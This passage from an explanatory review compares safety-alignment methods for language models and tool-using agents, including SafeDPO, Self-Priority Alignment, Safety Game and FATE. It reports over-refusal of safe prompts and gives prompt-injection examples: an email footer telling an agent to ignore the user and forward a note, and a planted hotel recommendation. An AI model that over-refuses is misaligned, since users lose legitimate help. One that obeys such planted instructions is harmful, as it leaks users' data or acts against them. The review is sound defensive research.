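loss = −log σ( β · log[p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β · log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] − Δ )

At the start of training, a margin of 5 raises the loss from 0.693 to about 5.01, so training pushes the two responses further apart before the updates shrink. The margin mattered less than the reordering. SafeDPO was already very safe with a margin of zero, and adding the margin to ordinary DPO didn't make it as safe. A margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

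### What SafeDPO gained and lost

The main tests used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. About 97% of SafeDPO's responses were rated harmless by a cost model from the same project, and all of them by GPT-4. Across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses were rated harmless.

Five human annotators then rated responses to 100 of the test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. Before safety training, the model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness.

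Unlike the human raters, GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives safer responses higher ratings even when asked only about helpfulness. The human ratings of helpfulness are more believable. But many of the test questions ask for something harmful, and the original model could score as helpful by answering them, so the human ratings don't mean that SafeDPO made the model half as useful to ordinary users.

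XSTest gives a better idea of what legitimate users lost:

| Training | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that prefer an unsafe response | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The SafeDPO model refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for the Safe RLHF model. It gave no harmful responses to the 200 unsafe prompts, while the Safe RLHF model gave 31. That could be a good tradeoff for a model that might be asked about weapons, but the extra refusals seem like a significant drawback for a general assistant.

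The version in the second row drops every pair whose more helpful response is unsafe. SafeDPO instead swaps the preference in such a pair if the other response is safe, and can add the margin. The swapped pairs teach the model to prefer a safe response to a more helpful one, and many of those safe responses are presumably refusals. These pairs seem to cause most of the added safety and most of the added over-refusal.

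Kim and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to the strictness of the safety rule, but it more likely occurs because the trained model falls short of the ideal model they derive and extends what it learned from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them. The ideal model does not favor refusals, and a request about killing someone in a video game has plenty of safe answers. If this explanation is right, training on lookalike prompts might help, as it did in the TARS experiments, without relaxing the safety rule.

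### A simpler safe-first rule

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tried a similar pairing rule as a baseline for their own method. Their "DPO-safe-first" rule chooses the more helpful response if both are safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. It differs from SafeDPO only when both responses are unsafe. SafeDPO discards those pairs, while DPO-safe-first trains the model towards the less harmful response.

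On Llama 3.1 8B, the results were much weaker than SafeDPO's:

| Measure | Safe RLHF | DPO-safe-first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (average cost with the sign reversed) | 5.44 | −0.45 |
| Harmlessness rated by GPT-4o | 8.44 | 6.53 |
| Helpfulness rated by GPT-4o | 5.94 | 5.60 |
| Benign questions refused | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| Training time on eight GPUs | 19 hours | 1 hour |

A harmlessness score below zero means the average response was on the unsafe side of the boundary. The rule needed few resources and caused few refusals, but it didn't make the model safe.

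Part of the reason may be that training on pairs of unsafe responses teaches the model to favour one over the other, when the aim is to produce neither. The lack of a margin probably isn't the explanation, because SafeDPO worked well without one. However, Liang and colleagues used different models and training settings, so we can't tell from their results why the two rules performed so differently. Even Safe RLHF's over-refusal rate depends heavily on the setup. It was 3.2% in the SafeDPO study and 21.2% in Liang and colleagues' study, which used a different starting model and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

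### Self-Priority Alignment: a model that grades itself

Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both depend on human safety labels. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents Self-Priority Alignment, which needs none because the model writes, scores and improves its own candidate responses.

For each prompt, the model writes several responses, with extra randomness and varied system prompts to make them differ. It scores each one for harmlessness (or honesty, for some prompts) and helpfulness according to written principles. It then uses all the responses and their scores to write one refined response, and scores that too.

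A small model can't reliably judge its own work, so two filters remove doubtful data. The consistency filter keeps a prompt only if the refined response scores higher than every original response on both criteria. Refinement is meant to improve the response, so if the model's own scores don't show an improvement, its scores for that prompt are suspect.

The other filter looks at how much the scores vary. It computes

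spread = variance of harmlessness × variance of helpfulness − covariance²

and keeps the prompt only if the spread is above zero and no higher than a set maximum. A very large spread suggests erratic scoring. When Huang and colleagues compared scores from the small model Mistral 7B with GPT-4o's, agreement fell sharply as they included the prompts with more variable scores. A spread of zero is supposed to mean that the responses are too alike to be informative. But the spread is also zero whenever the scores fall on a straight line, as with harmlessness and helpfulness scores of (9, 2), (8, 4) and (7, 6). Those responses differ a good deal, and they show exactly the conflict that the method is meant to resolve.

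### A threshold in the definition, an ordering in the pairs

Huang and colleagues define priority alignment as making sure that the primary goal "meets a predefined safety threshold" before optimising the secondary one, but their rule for building preference pairs has no such threshold. They always label the response with the higher harmlessness score as chosen, and use helpfulness only to break ties.

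A refusal might score 10 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, while a careful answer scores 9 and 8. With a harmlessness threshold of 8, both are safe enough, so the careful answer ranks higher because it is more helpful. Under the pair rule, the refusal ranks higher because it scores one point more for harmlessness.

Two other parts of the method could make this worse. To avoid training on trivial differences, the pair rule requires a minimum gap between the two responses, measured as the difference in harmlessness plus the difference in helpfulness. Here the gap is 1 + 7 = 8, so the refusal's lack of helpfulness helps the pair qualify. The training loss also gives more weight to pairs whose total scores are further apart. The totals here are 11 and 17, a difference of 6, so this pair counts for more than one in which a response scoring (9, 8) beats one scoring (8, 7). In pairs like this,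 where the rejected answer has the higher total, the weight increases as the rejected answer gets better.

The consistency filter counters much of this. The refined response has to be both more harmless and more helpful than every original, so it is the chosen response in any pair that includes it. Plaut's average-score pairs also satisfied this Pareto dominance. If a refusal already has the maximum harmlessness score, such as 10 out of 10 in the example above, no refined response can score higher, so the filter removes the whole prompt from training.

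A refusal with a slightly lower score could still be preferred to a careful answer. Suppose the refusal scores 9 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, the careful answer 8 and 8, and the refined response 10 and 9. The prompt passes the consistency filter, and the pair rule as written also permits pairs of original responses, including one that prefers the refusal to the careful answer. With four original responses, four possible pairs include the refined response and six don't. Requiring every pair to satisfy dominance, or applying the threshold from the definition, would remove the problem.

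### The results on WildGuard

The clearest sign of the danger is in the results for Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard, a dataset of safety-related prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses out of 10:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Imitation of the preferred responses | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| Self-Priority Alignment | 8.85 | 6.22 |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate only the preferred responses made it much more harmless but nearly halved its helpfulness score, from 6.09 to 3.20. The drop would make sense if many of the preferred responses were refusals. Self-Priority Alignment, which also learns from the rejected responses, improved both scores, although the gain in helpfulness was small. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, however, imitation slightly improved both scores.

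A safety-first ordering ranks the model trained by imitation above the one trained with Self-Priority Alignment, because its harmlessness score is higher (9.79 against 8.85). The imitation model also ranks higher on the combined scores that Huang and colleagues use elsewhere in the study. Those scores count harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness, and on these figures any weight above about 3.2 favors the imitation model. Most people would probably still choose the Self-Priority Alignment model because it is more balanced, but that makes sense only if 8.85 is already safe enough, which is the threshold rule in the definition.

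Huang and colleagues also compared Self-Priority Alignment with training on pairs chosen by weighted score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with harmlessness and helpfulness weighted 9 to 1, the weighted method matched Self-Priority Alignment's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored 6.17 for helpfulness, against 7.14. Since the weighted method had no refined responses, the difference may reflect better candidates more than a better ordering. The filters seem to have contributed less. Removing both lowered harmlessness and helpfulness, but in some cases by little more than 0.1.

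The trade-off came back when the test prompts were from a different dataset than the training prompts. After a Llama model was trained with the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, its harmlessness score on WildGuard rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness score fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

### Choosing when the model answers

A selection rule is hard to judge from a trained model because the result also depends on the candidates, the loss and the training settings. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) avoids training by choosing among candidates when the model answers a user, leaving the model unchanged.

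Each candidate pool includes a safe refusal as a fallback. The method measures how much more helpful each candidate is than the fallback (its gain) and how much riskier (its extra risk). It then assigns each candidate a probability, π, in order to

maximise the sum of π × gain, subject to the sum of π × extra risk ≤ T

where T is the risk limit for that prompt.

Suppose a careful answer has a gain of 0.8 and an extra risk of 0.3, an unsafe answer has a gain of 1.0 and an extra risk of 0.9, and T is 0.2. Best-of-N selection, which takes the most helpful of N candidates, picks the unsafe answer. A threshold filter that removes every answer with an extra risk above 0.2 leaves only the refusal. Constrained selection gives the careful answer two thirds of the time and the refusal one third, for an average extra risk of 0.2.

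This is again an average limit, though it applies to one prompt at a time, and a loose limit again allows some unsafe answers. If T were 0.5, the best mixture would give the careful answer two thirds of the time and the unsafe answer one third. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also suggest a non-random version that always gives the most probable candidate. With T at 0.2, this version would give the careful answer every time, even though that answer's extra risk of 0.3 is over the limit.

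They compared the rules on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 existing responses labelled by people. Every rule used the same risk scores from the classifier Llama Guard 3. The best threshold filter, among cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, picked a safe response for 338 requests (77%). Constrained selection did so for 419 (95%). Most of the difference came from responses that people had judged safe but that the classifier gave a 10% to 50% chance of being unsafe.

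Constrained selection, the threshold filter and best-of-N gave similar results on everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The candidates were all low-risk, so the safety condition had little to exclude. A more elaborate rule is therefore worth using only when the pool contains both safe and risky candidates.

SORRY-Bench contains only unsafe requests, so the 419 safe choices can't reveal over-refusal. The rule also depends on accurate scores. When the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored the candidates itself, constrained selection picked an unsafe response 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best of the other methods.

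A developer could use the same rule to choose training targets, though Nguyen and Tran-Thanh didn't test this. But under a loose limit, a target drawn from the mixture would sometimes be the unsafe answer.

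## How FATE selects responses with thresholds and a Pareto front

Safe RLHF and SafeDPO look for the most helpful response that meets a safety condition. FATE, a method for training agents that use tools, instead sets minimum scores for completing the task, not refusing unnecessarily and using tools properly, but none for safety. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, designed it to avoid producing agents that look safe only because they refuse.

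FATE is short for Failure-Trajectory Evolution. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, rewrites its failed attempts, and trains on the best rewrites. The default is two rounds.

### Eight repairs for each failure

The tasks are of three types. On a benign task, the agent should do what the user asked. On an attacked but legitimate task, the user's request is fine, but something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains planted instructions (an attack called indirect prompt injection). On a harmful-request task, the agent should refuse. Yin and colleagues drew the tasks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo for planted instructions and AgentHarm for harmful requests.

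A verifier gives each trajectory four scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures | Basis for the score on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether the agent avoided malicious or unauthorised instructions | Whether the planted instruction succeeded |
| Utility | Whether it completed the legitimate task | Whether the original task succeeded |
| Over-refusal control | Whether it avoided unnecessary refusal | Whether it refused a benign task |
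| Trajectory control | Whether its tool calls and changes were valid and safe | A check of the tool calls and the resulting state |

Security is FATE's safety score, and utility is its helpfulness score. Higher scores are better in every row, so an agent that refuses a legitimate task scores low on over-refusal control.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to find a message from a travel coordinator and add the flight's arrival time to a project note. The email includes the time, but its footer contains an instruction to ignore the user and forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to forward the note and never updates it. This trajectory scores 0 for security, 0.25 for utility, 1 for over-refusal control and 0.40 for trajectory control.

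FATE then gives the same model a repair prompt containing the original task, the failed trajectory and the verifier's feedback on all four scores. The model is instructed to write a corrected trajectory that ignores planted instructions, finishes the task if it is benign or recoverable, and refuses only if the request is harmful. It writes eight repairs, which form the candidate pool. In the repair that FATE selected for the travel example, the agent reopens the email, takes only the arrival time from it, updates the note and sends nothing.

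Because the same model writes the repairs, FATE doesn't need a human expert or a stronger model to write them. Yin and colleagues also wanted the repairs to stay close to the mistakes this model makes. But a model that followed a planted instruction once may do so again. They found unsafe trajectories, bare refusals, invalid tool calls and unfinished tasks among the raw repairs from an 8-billion-parameter model.

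The verifier therefore scores every repair from scratch. For tasks that run in a simulated environment, it resets the environment, carries out the repair and checks the result. This is more reliable than the check in Self-Priority Alignment, where the model grades its own responses.

### The minimum scores

FATE next drops every repair that falls below a feasibility threshold. The thresholds depend on the type of task, as do the weights that FATE uses later to break ties:

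| Score | Weight: benign | Weight: attacked but legitimate | Weight: harmful request | Minimum: benign | Minimum: attacked but legitimate | Minimum: harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | none | none | none |
| Utility | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Over-refusal control | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Trajectory control | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

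A repair has to meet all three minimums for its task type. On a benign task, an agent that refuses fails the minimums for utility and over-refusal control, however secure it is. On a harmful request, there is little or nothing legitimate to complete, so the utility minimum drops to 0.20.

FATE keeps the Pareto front of the remaining feasible repairs, using all four scores. With this many scores, two repairs can easily each beat the other on at least one, so the front will often hold more than one candidate.

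### The shortfall penalty

To choose among the repairs on the front, FATE uses a weighted score with a penalty for the worst weakness:

tie-breaking score = sum of (weight × score) − λ × largest of (weight × (1 − score))

The shortfall is 1 − score, and the penalty is the largest weighted shortfall multiplied by λ. If a repair for an attacked task scores 0.6 for security and 1 on everything else, its weighted score is 0.86 and its largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. With λ = 1, its tie-breaking score is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72.

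Because the four weights for each task type add up to 1, the same formula can take another form:

tie-breaking score = 1 − (sum of weighted shortfalls + λ × largest weighted shortfall)

Engineers have long used scores of this kind to choose among designs. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compared a score based on the largest shortfall with a weighted sum on two artificial Pareto fronts. On the front with a dent, the weighted sum picked only the extremes at every weight, while the shortfall score could also pick compromises.

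The same thing happens with the refusal at (1, 0), the unsafe answer at (0, 1) and the compromise at (0.45, 0.45), where no weighted score could select the compromise. With equal weights, the compromise has a weighted score of 0.45 and a largest weighted shortfall of 0.275. For the refusal and the unsafe answer, both values are 0.5. The compromise is therefore selected once λ exceeds about 0.22.

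Frommann gave the largest shortfall a thousand times as much weight as the sum, which would be a λ of 1,000 in FATE's formula. When λ is near zero, FATE's score is close to a weighted sum. Yin and colleagues' tables of settings list learning rates, weights and thresholds, but not λ.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent has failed a legitimate task that was under attack, like the one with the travel email, and its candidate pool includes these four repairs. The scores are illustrative, and the last two columns use this task type's weights and λ = 1.

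| Repair | Security | Utility | Over-refusal control | Trajectory control | Weighted score | Tie-breaking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: declines the whole task | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Balanced repair: updates the note, ignores the footer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.825 |
| Insecure success: updates the note but also obeys the footer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
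| Weak attempt: gets part of the way, with some doubtful steps | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The thresholds remove two of the repairs. The refusal falls below the minimums for utility and over-refusal control, and the weak attempt falls below the minimums for utility and trajectory control. The balanced repair and the insecure success both pass.

The balanced repair is better on security and trajectory control, but the insecure success has the higher utility score, so neither dominates the other and both are on the Pareto front. The balanced repair then wins on the tie-breaking score, 0.825 to 0.26. The insecure success loses 0.35 twice for its security shortfall, once in the weighted score and again in the penalty.

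A plain weighted score would also have chosen the balanced repair, but the two rules differ when the pool lacks a good repair. If the model had written only the refusal and the weak attempt, FATE would keep neither. The weighted score would pick the refusal, by 0.55 to 0.52, and training would make the agent more likely to refuse.

### From the front to a training target

FATE doesn't automatically train on the top-scoring repair. It gives each repair on the Pareto front a probability of becoming the training target:

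target probability = q × e^(β × tie-breaking score) / (sum of the same quantity over the whole front)

Here q is the model's probability of writing that repair, and every repair off the Pareto front gets a target probability of zero. A larger β gives the tie-breaking score more weight. SafeDPO's formula for its ideal model divides the reward by β, so a larger β there has the opposite effect. Yin and colleagues either draw a target from this distribution or take its most probable repairs.

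In the worked example, the insecure success still has some chance of becoming the target. How large a chance depends on β and on how readily the model writes such repairs:

| β | Chance of the insecure success if both repairs are equally likely | Chance if the model is four times as likely to write the insecure one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 69% |
| 5 | 6% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1% |

The paper gives no value for β either. (It does give a setting of 0.01 with a similar symbol, but that one limits how far reinforcement learning can move the model.)

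The factor q could strongly affect which repair becomes the target if a developer applied the formula literally. A trajectory's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so two repairs of ordinary length can easily differ in probability by a factor of a thousand. If the insecure success were a thousand times as likely as the balanced repair, β would have to exceed about 12 before the balanced repair became the more probable target. The formula also counts these probabilities twice, because the model already used them to write the eight repairs. Leaving q out and ranking the repairs on the front by their tie-breaking scores would avoid both problems.

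### No minimum for security

In the worked example, the insecure success loses only because a better repair is also on the front. Without the balanced repair, the insecure success would be the only one of the remaining three responses to meet the thresholds. It would then be the only response on the front, so its target probability would be 1 for any λ and β, and the agent would train on a trajectory that obeyed the planted instruction.

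The threshold for trajectory control may prevent many such cases. In the travel example, the attempt to forward the note counted as an unauthorised action and lowered the control score to 0.40, below the 0.70 that FATE requires. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that starts helping a user break into someone else's account scores 0 for security and 0.45 for control. The control threshold would reject both responses, as a security threshold would.

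But an agent can obey a planted instruction without making an improper tool call. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes another method for training safer agents, gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asks the agent to check a hotel's reviews and reserve a room if the rating is above 4. The reviews contain a planted instruction to recommend a different hotel. The agent repeats the recommendation, then books the hotel the user wanted. AgentDojo's verifier records that the planted instruction succeeded, even though the agent made exactly the tool calls the task required. FATE could plausibly score this trajectory 0 for security and close to 1 for everything else.

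For harmful requests, the thresholds could even make FATE drop a refusal and keep a harmful trajectory. In the account example, the failed trajectory scored 0.65 for utility because it advanced the harmful goal, and 1 for over-refusal control because it refused no benign task. With a control score of 0.70, it would have met every minimum, while a bare refusal might have missed the utility minimum of 0.20. The outcome depends on the verifier. AgentHarm's utility score is supposed to reflect "benign or safe-task completion", so a plain refusal may score high enough to pass. In this case, FATE selected a repair that refused and then offered advice on securing and recovering accounts.

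Which repairs stay on the front also depends on how finely the verifier grades. If it gave only 0 or 1 on each score, every repair that met the thresholds would have a 1 for utility, over-refusal control and trajectory control, so any secure repair among them would dominate any insecure one. An insecure repair could stay on the front only if no secure repair had met the thresholds. With partial credit, it can stay on the front alongside a more secure repair if it is slightly more useful.

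A minimum security score would be easy to add. Setting it at 0.70 would remove the insecure success from the worked example and leave the balanced repair as the only candidate. Yin and colleagues don't explain why they left it out. One drawback is that more failures would have no acceptable repair.

### What the propositions guarantee

Yin and colleagues prove two propositions and a theorem about the targets that FATE selects. Proposition 1 shows that if at least one repair is on the Pareto front, FATE selects only targets on the front, which therefore meet the minimums for utility, over-refusal control and trajectory control. Proposition 2 shows that a feasible repair has zero probability of becoming the target if another feasible repair dominates it.

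Both follow almost immediately from the formula, which sets the target probability to zero for every response off the Pareto front, but they are still useful for showing what FATE excludes. If the verifier scores it correctly, a bare refusal can't become the target on a legitimate task that has been attacked. But security has no guaranteed minimum, so Proposition 1 applies equally to the insecure success and the balanced repair.

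The theorem explains where the formula for target probabilities comes from. Among all the ways of spreading probability over the front, FATE's is the only one that maximises

average tie-breaking score − (1/β) × distance from the model's own probabilities

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Target selection is thus a compromise between picking high-scoring repairs and picking repairs that the model would readily write. The theorem also requires a front with at least one repair on it.

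All three results assume the verifier's scores are correct, so they can't protect against a verifier that misses an unsafe action. They also apply only to the training examples, not to the trained agent. Yin and colleagues state that they claim neither real-world safety nor convergence over repeated rounds.

### When no repair is good enough

If the pool contains only the refusal and the weak attempt, nothing meets the thresholds, so the Pareto front is empty and the formula for target probabilities divides zero by zero. The published algorithm has no separate instruction for an empty front. The natural reading is that FATE skips the failure, which is what "keeps neither" meant above, but a developer would have to add that step.

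Empty fronts could be common for a weak model. If each repair had an independent 10% chance of meeting the thresholds, all eight would miss them 43% of the time. At 30%, this falls to about 6%. The paper reports that each round trains on 2,048 selected repairs, but not how many failures had no repair that met the thresholds.

Skipping these failures seems safer than training on a bad repair, but it tilts the training data towards mistakes the model can already fix. The hardest failures, where the agent most needs an example, contribute nothing. Later rounds may recover some of them, because the improved model attempts the tasks again and writes new repairs.

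Other methods select a candidate even when none is acceptable. Yin and colleagues cite NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals, as one source for their selection procedure. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) explains that NSGA-II can compare two infeasible candidates by choosing the one with the smaller violation. In the worked example, the refusal falls short by 0.6 on utility and 0.7 on over-refusal control, a total of 1.3. The weak attempt falls short by 0.2 on utility and 0.1 on over-refusal control, a total of 0.3, so this rule would choose the weak attempt.

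*Reinforcement Learning-Guided NSGA-II Enhanced with Gray Relational Coefficient for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) applies the algorithm to share portfolios and uses a more lenient variant, which treats a candidate as feasible if its violation is within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, the weak attempt would count as feasible.

That makes sense for an evolving population, where a poor candidate may lead to a good one, but less sense for imitation, because the agent would learn to copy a trajectory that scored 0.5 for security and left the task mostly undone.

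Nguyen and Tran-Thanh resolve the same problem the opposite way, by falling back on a safe refusal. Their method has to return something because it chooses a reply for a user who is waiting, whereas a training method can leave an example out.

There is also a way to use part of a failed trajectory. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, studied agents that fix software bugs, where developers usually train only on successful runs. In one large dataset, this meant discarding about 61% of the runs. Slinko and colleagues had a language model label the harmful steps in failed runs. They left those steps in place as context but didn't train the agent to imitate them. The agents then solved these shares of a set of test problems:

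| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful and failed runs, imitating every step | 28.5% |
| Successful and failed runs, without imitating harmful steps | 32.2% |

Discarding failed runs was therefore better than copying them whole, but using their good steps was slightly better. Nobody has tried using the good steps from FATE's rejected repairs. That would depend on finding the harmful steps, and the labelling model in the software study caught only 28% of the steps that people marked as harmful. A missed step might waste some effort when an agent is fixing a bug, but it could be the whole attack when an agent is reading a planted instruction.

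### Training on the selected repairs

After selecting its targets, FATE trains the agent in two stages. The first uses LoRA to teach the agent to imitate the selected repair when given the repair prompt.

FATE keeps the failed trajectory and the verifier's feedback in the prompt at this stage, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training removes the written policy. The agent therefore directly practises correcting a mistake that the verifier has identified, but in use it will have only the task and must avoid the mistake the first time. The two skills presumably overlap, and the improvements on unseen tasks described in the next section suggest that the training carries over.

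The second stage is reinforcement learning, which Yin and colleagues call Pareto-Front Policy Optimization (PFPO). For each repair prompt, the agent writes eight new trajectories and the verifier scores them. As in GRPO, the training signal compares each trajectory's reward with the group's average, but PFPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would amplify tiny differences in reward.

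PFPO uses the tie-breaking score as the reward for every trajectory the agent writes. It doesn't apply the thresholds or, despite its name, compute a Pareto front. FATE first used this score only to choose among acceptable repairs, but PFPO also uses it to rank refusals, weak attempts and insecure successes against one another.

If the four trajectories from the worked example made up a group, with λ = 1, they would receive these signals:

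| Trajectory | Reward | Difference from average | Difference if the balanced repair is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Balanced repair | 0.825 | +0.41 | – |
| Insecure success | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Weak attempt | 0.34 | −0.08 | +0.06 |

If the group includes the balanced repair, training pushes the agent towards it and away from the rest. Otherwise, training favours the weak attempt, even though the thresholds would have excluded that attempt from the imitation stage.

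Much of this depends on λ. When λ is zero, the insecure success scores highest of the three remaining trajectories (0.61), followed by the refusal (0.55) and the weak attempt (0.52). The weak attempt overtakes the refusal once λ passes 0.25, and the insecure success once λ passes about 0.53. The insecure success scores higher than the refusal until λ reaches 1.2.

The refusal scores so low because it is penalised twice for the same behaviour. It loses 0.30 for utility and 0.15 for over-refusal control by declining a legitimate task, while the insecure success loses 0.35 for security and 0.04 for control by obeying the planted instruction. This should discourage over-refusal. But when the agent can't find a safe way to finish a task, most people would rather it refused than leaked the user's files, and with a λ below 1.2 the insecure success gets a higher reward than the refusal.

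The imitation stage should make such groups less common, since it has already taught the agent to write more balanced repairs. Still, without knowing λ, readers can't tell from the paper how its reward ranked a refusal against an insecure success.

Mao and colleagues use a similar reward in SafeEvolve, and it has a similar ambiguity. It is the utility score on ordinary tasks and the safety score on harmful requests. On tasks with planted instructions, it is

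reward = a × utility + b × safety + c × utility × safety

where a, b and c are fixed weights. As with OpenAI's product rule, the product is zero for both a complete refusal and a complete but insecure success. The refusal therefore earns b and the insecure success earns a, so a developer who wants the refusal to rank higher has to make b larger than a.

SafeEvolve's imitation stage uses only trajectories that pass both the safety and the utility verifiers, whereas FATE's thresholds don't include a safety check. When Mao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO on the same reward, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 59.79% to 30.93%. With the full SafeEvolve method, it rose to 61.86%. The full method also gave the agent a set of written safety instructions that developed during training, so the difference can't be attributed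 to the filtered examples alone.

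## What the FATE experiments show

FATE made every model that Yin and colleagues tested both safer and more useful. Most of the safety gain seems to have come from training on repaired failures, and the rest from how FATE chose among the repairs.

### The benchmarks and models

The training and test tasks came from two benchmarks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covers planted instructions. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, and combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 security tests. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. Ordinary program code then checks whether the user got what they asked for and whether the attacker did. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction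 might fool it too.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) includes 110 harmful tasks and expands them to 440 by adding hints or leaving out details. One task tells the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. Its harmless counterpart asks the agent to email a consulate about a lost passport. The tools are simulated, and the scoring relies mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent wrote to the right address.

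Yin and colleagues trained their agents on one set of these tasks and tested them on a separate set, averaging the results over three runs. The paper doesn't give the size of either set or name the AgentDojo attack it used. The main tests covered five open-weight models from different developers, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A further test covered six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

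### Safer agents that also finished more tasks

These are the results for Qwen3-8B after two rounds of FATE, as proportions of the relevant tasks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.812 | 0.540 |
| Task success under attack | 0.132 | 0.392 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.719 | 0.125 |
| Valid refusal of harmful requests | 0.156 | 0.812 |
| Benign task success | 0.742 | 0.836 |
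| Broad refusal (of benign or recoverable tasks) | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The agent completed more benign tasks and refused slightly fewer of them, while its attack success and harmful compliance fell. An agent that had only learned to refuse would also have lower attack success and harmful compliance, but it would complete fewer benign tasks.

The agent was still far from secure after training. More than half of the attacks succeeded, and the success rate was highest in banking, at 0.594.

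The other four models improved by similar amounts. Across all five, attack success fell by between 0.236 and 0.272, and task success under attack rose by between 0.258 and 0.262. These ranges are narrow for models with such different training. Broad refusal fell in every model.

Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest improved the least. Attack success for the 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 0.884 to 0.718, and it still completed only 0.203 of its tasks under attack. The 32-billion-parameter model ended with an attack success of 0.384 and completed 0.566 of its tasks under attack. This fits Yin and colleagues' acknowledgment that a weak model may be unable to write a good repair for a complex failure, leaving none to select.

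### The 33.5% headline

The paper's abstract states that FATE reduces attack success by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% "compared with strong baselines". Both figures actually compare the trained Qwen3-8B with the same model before training. Attack success fell from 0.812 to 0.540 (33.5%), and harmful compliance fell from 0.719 to 0.125 (82.6%).

The paper also compares FATE with four existing methods, all using Qwen3-8B. ReAct prompts the agent to reason in writing between actions, and Reflexion adds notes on the agent's earlier failures. The Tool Filter limits which tools the agent can use on a task, and the PI Detector checks tool outputs for planted instructions.

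| Method | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.132 | 0.719 |
| ReAct | 0.736 | 0.184 | 0.656 |
| Reflexion | 0.674 | 0.236 | 0.281 |
| PI Detector | 0.604 | 0.348 | – |
| Tool Filter | 0.552 | 0.312 | – |
| FATE | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 |

FATE's attack success was 0.540, only about 2% lower than the 0.552 of the best rival defence, the Tool Filter, and the difference could easily be due to chance. FATE had a clearer advantage in task success, beating the Tool Filter by 0.080 and the PI Detector by 0.044. Its harmful compliance was also less than half of Reflexion's.

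A developer could use both training and a filter, since a filter can run on top of a trained agent. Yin and colleagues don't report testing the two together.

### What the selection rule added

To find out which parts of FATE mattered, Yin and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, again with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance | Valid refusal |
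|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FATE | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 | 0.812 |
| Selection by security alone | 0.552 | 0.286 | 0.141 | 0.703 |
| No over-refusal objective | 0.558 | 0.302 | 0.156 | 0.734 |
| No Pareto-front selection | 0.586 | 0.332 | 0.203 | 0.719 |
| No reinforcement learning (PFPO) | 0.572 | 0.361 | 0.172 | 0.750 |
| Repairs from a stronger model | 0.568 | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.734 |
| No rescoring of repairs | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.625 |
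| Random choice of repair | 0.642 | 0.258 | 0.328 | 0.578 |
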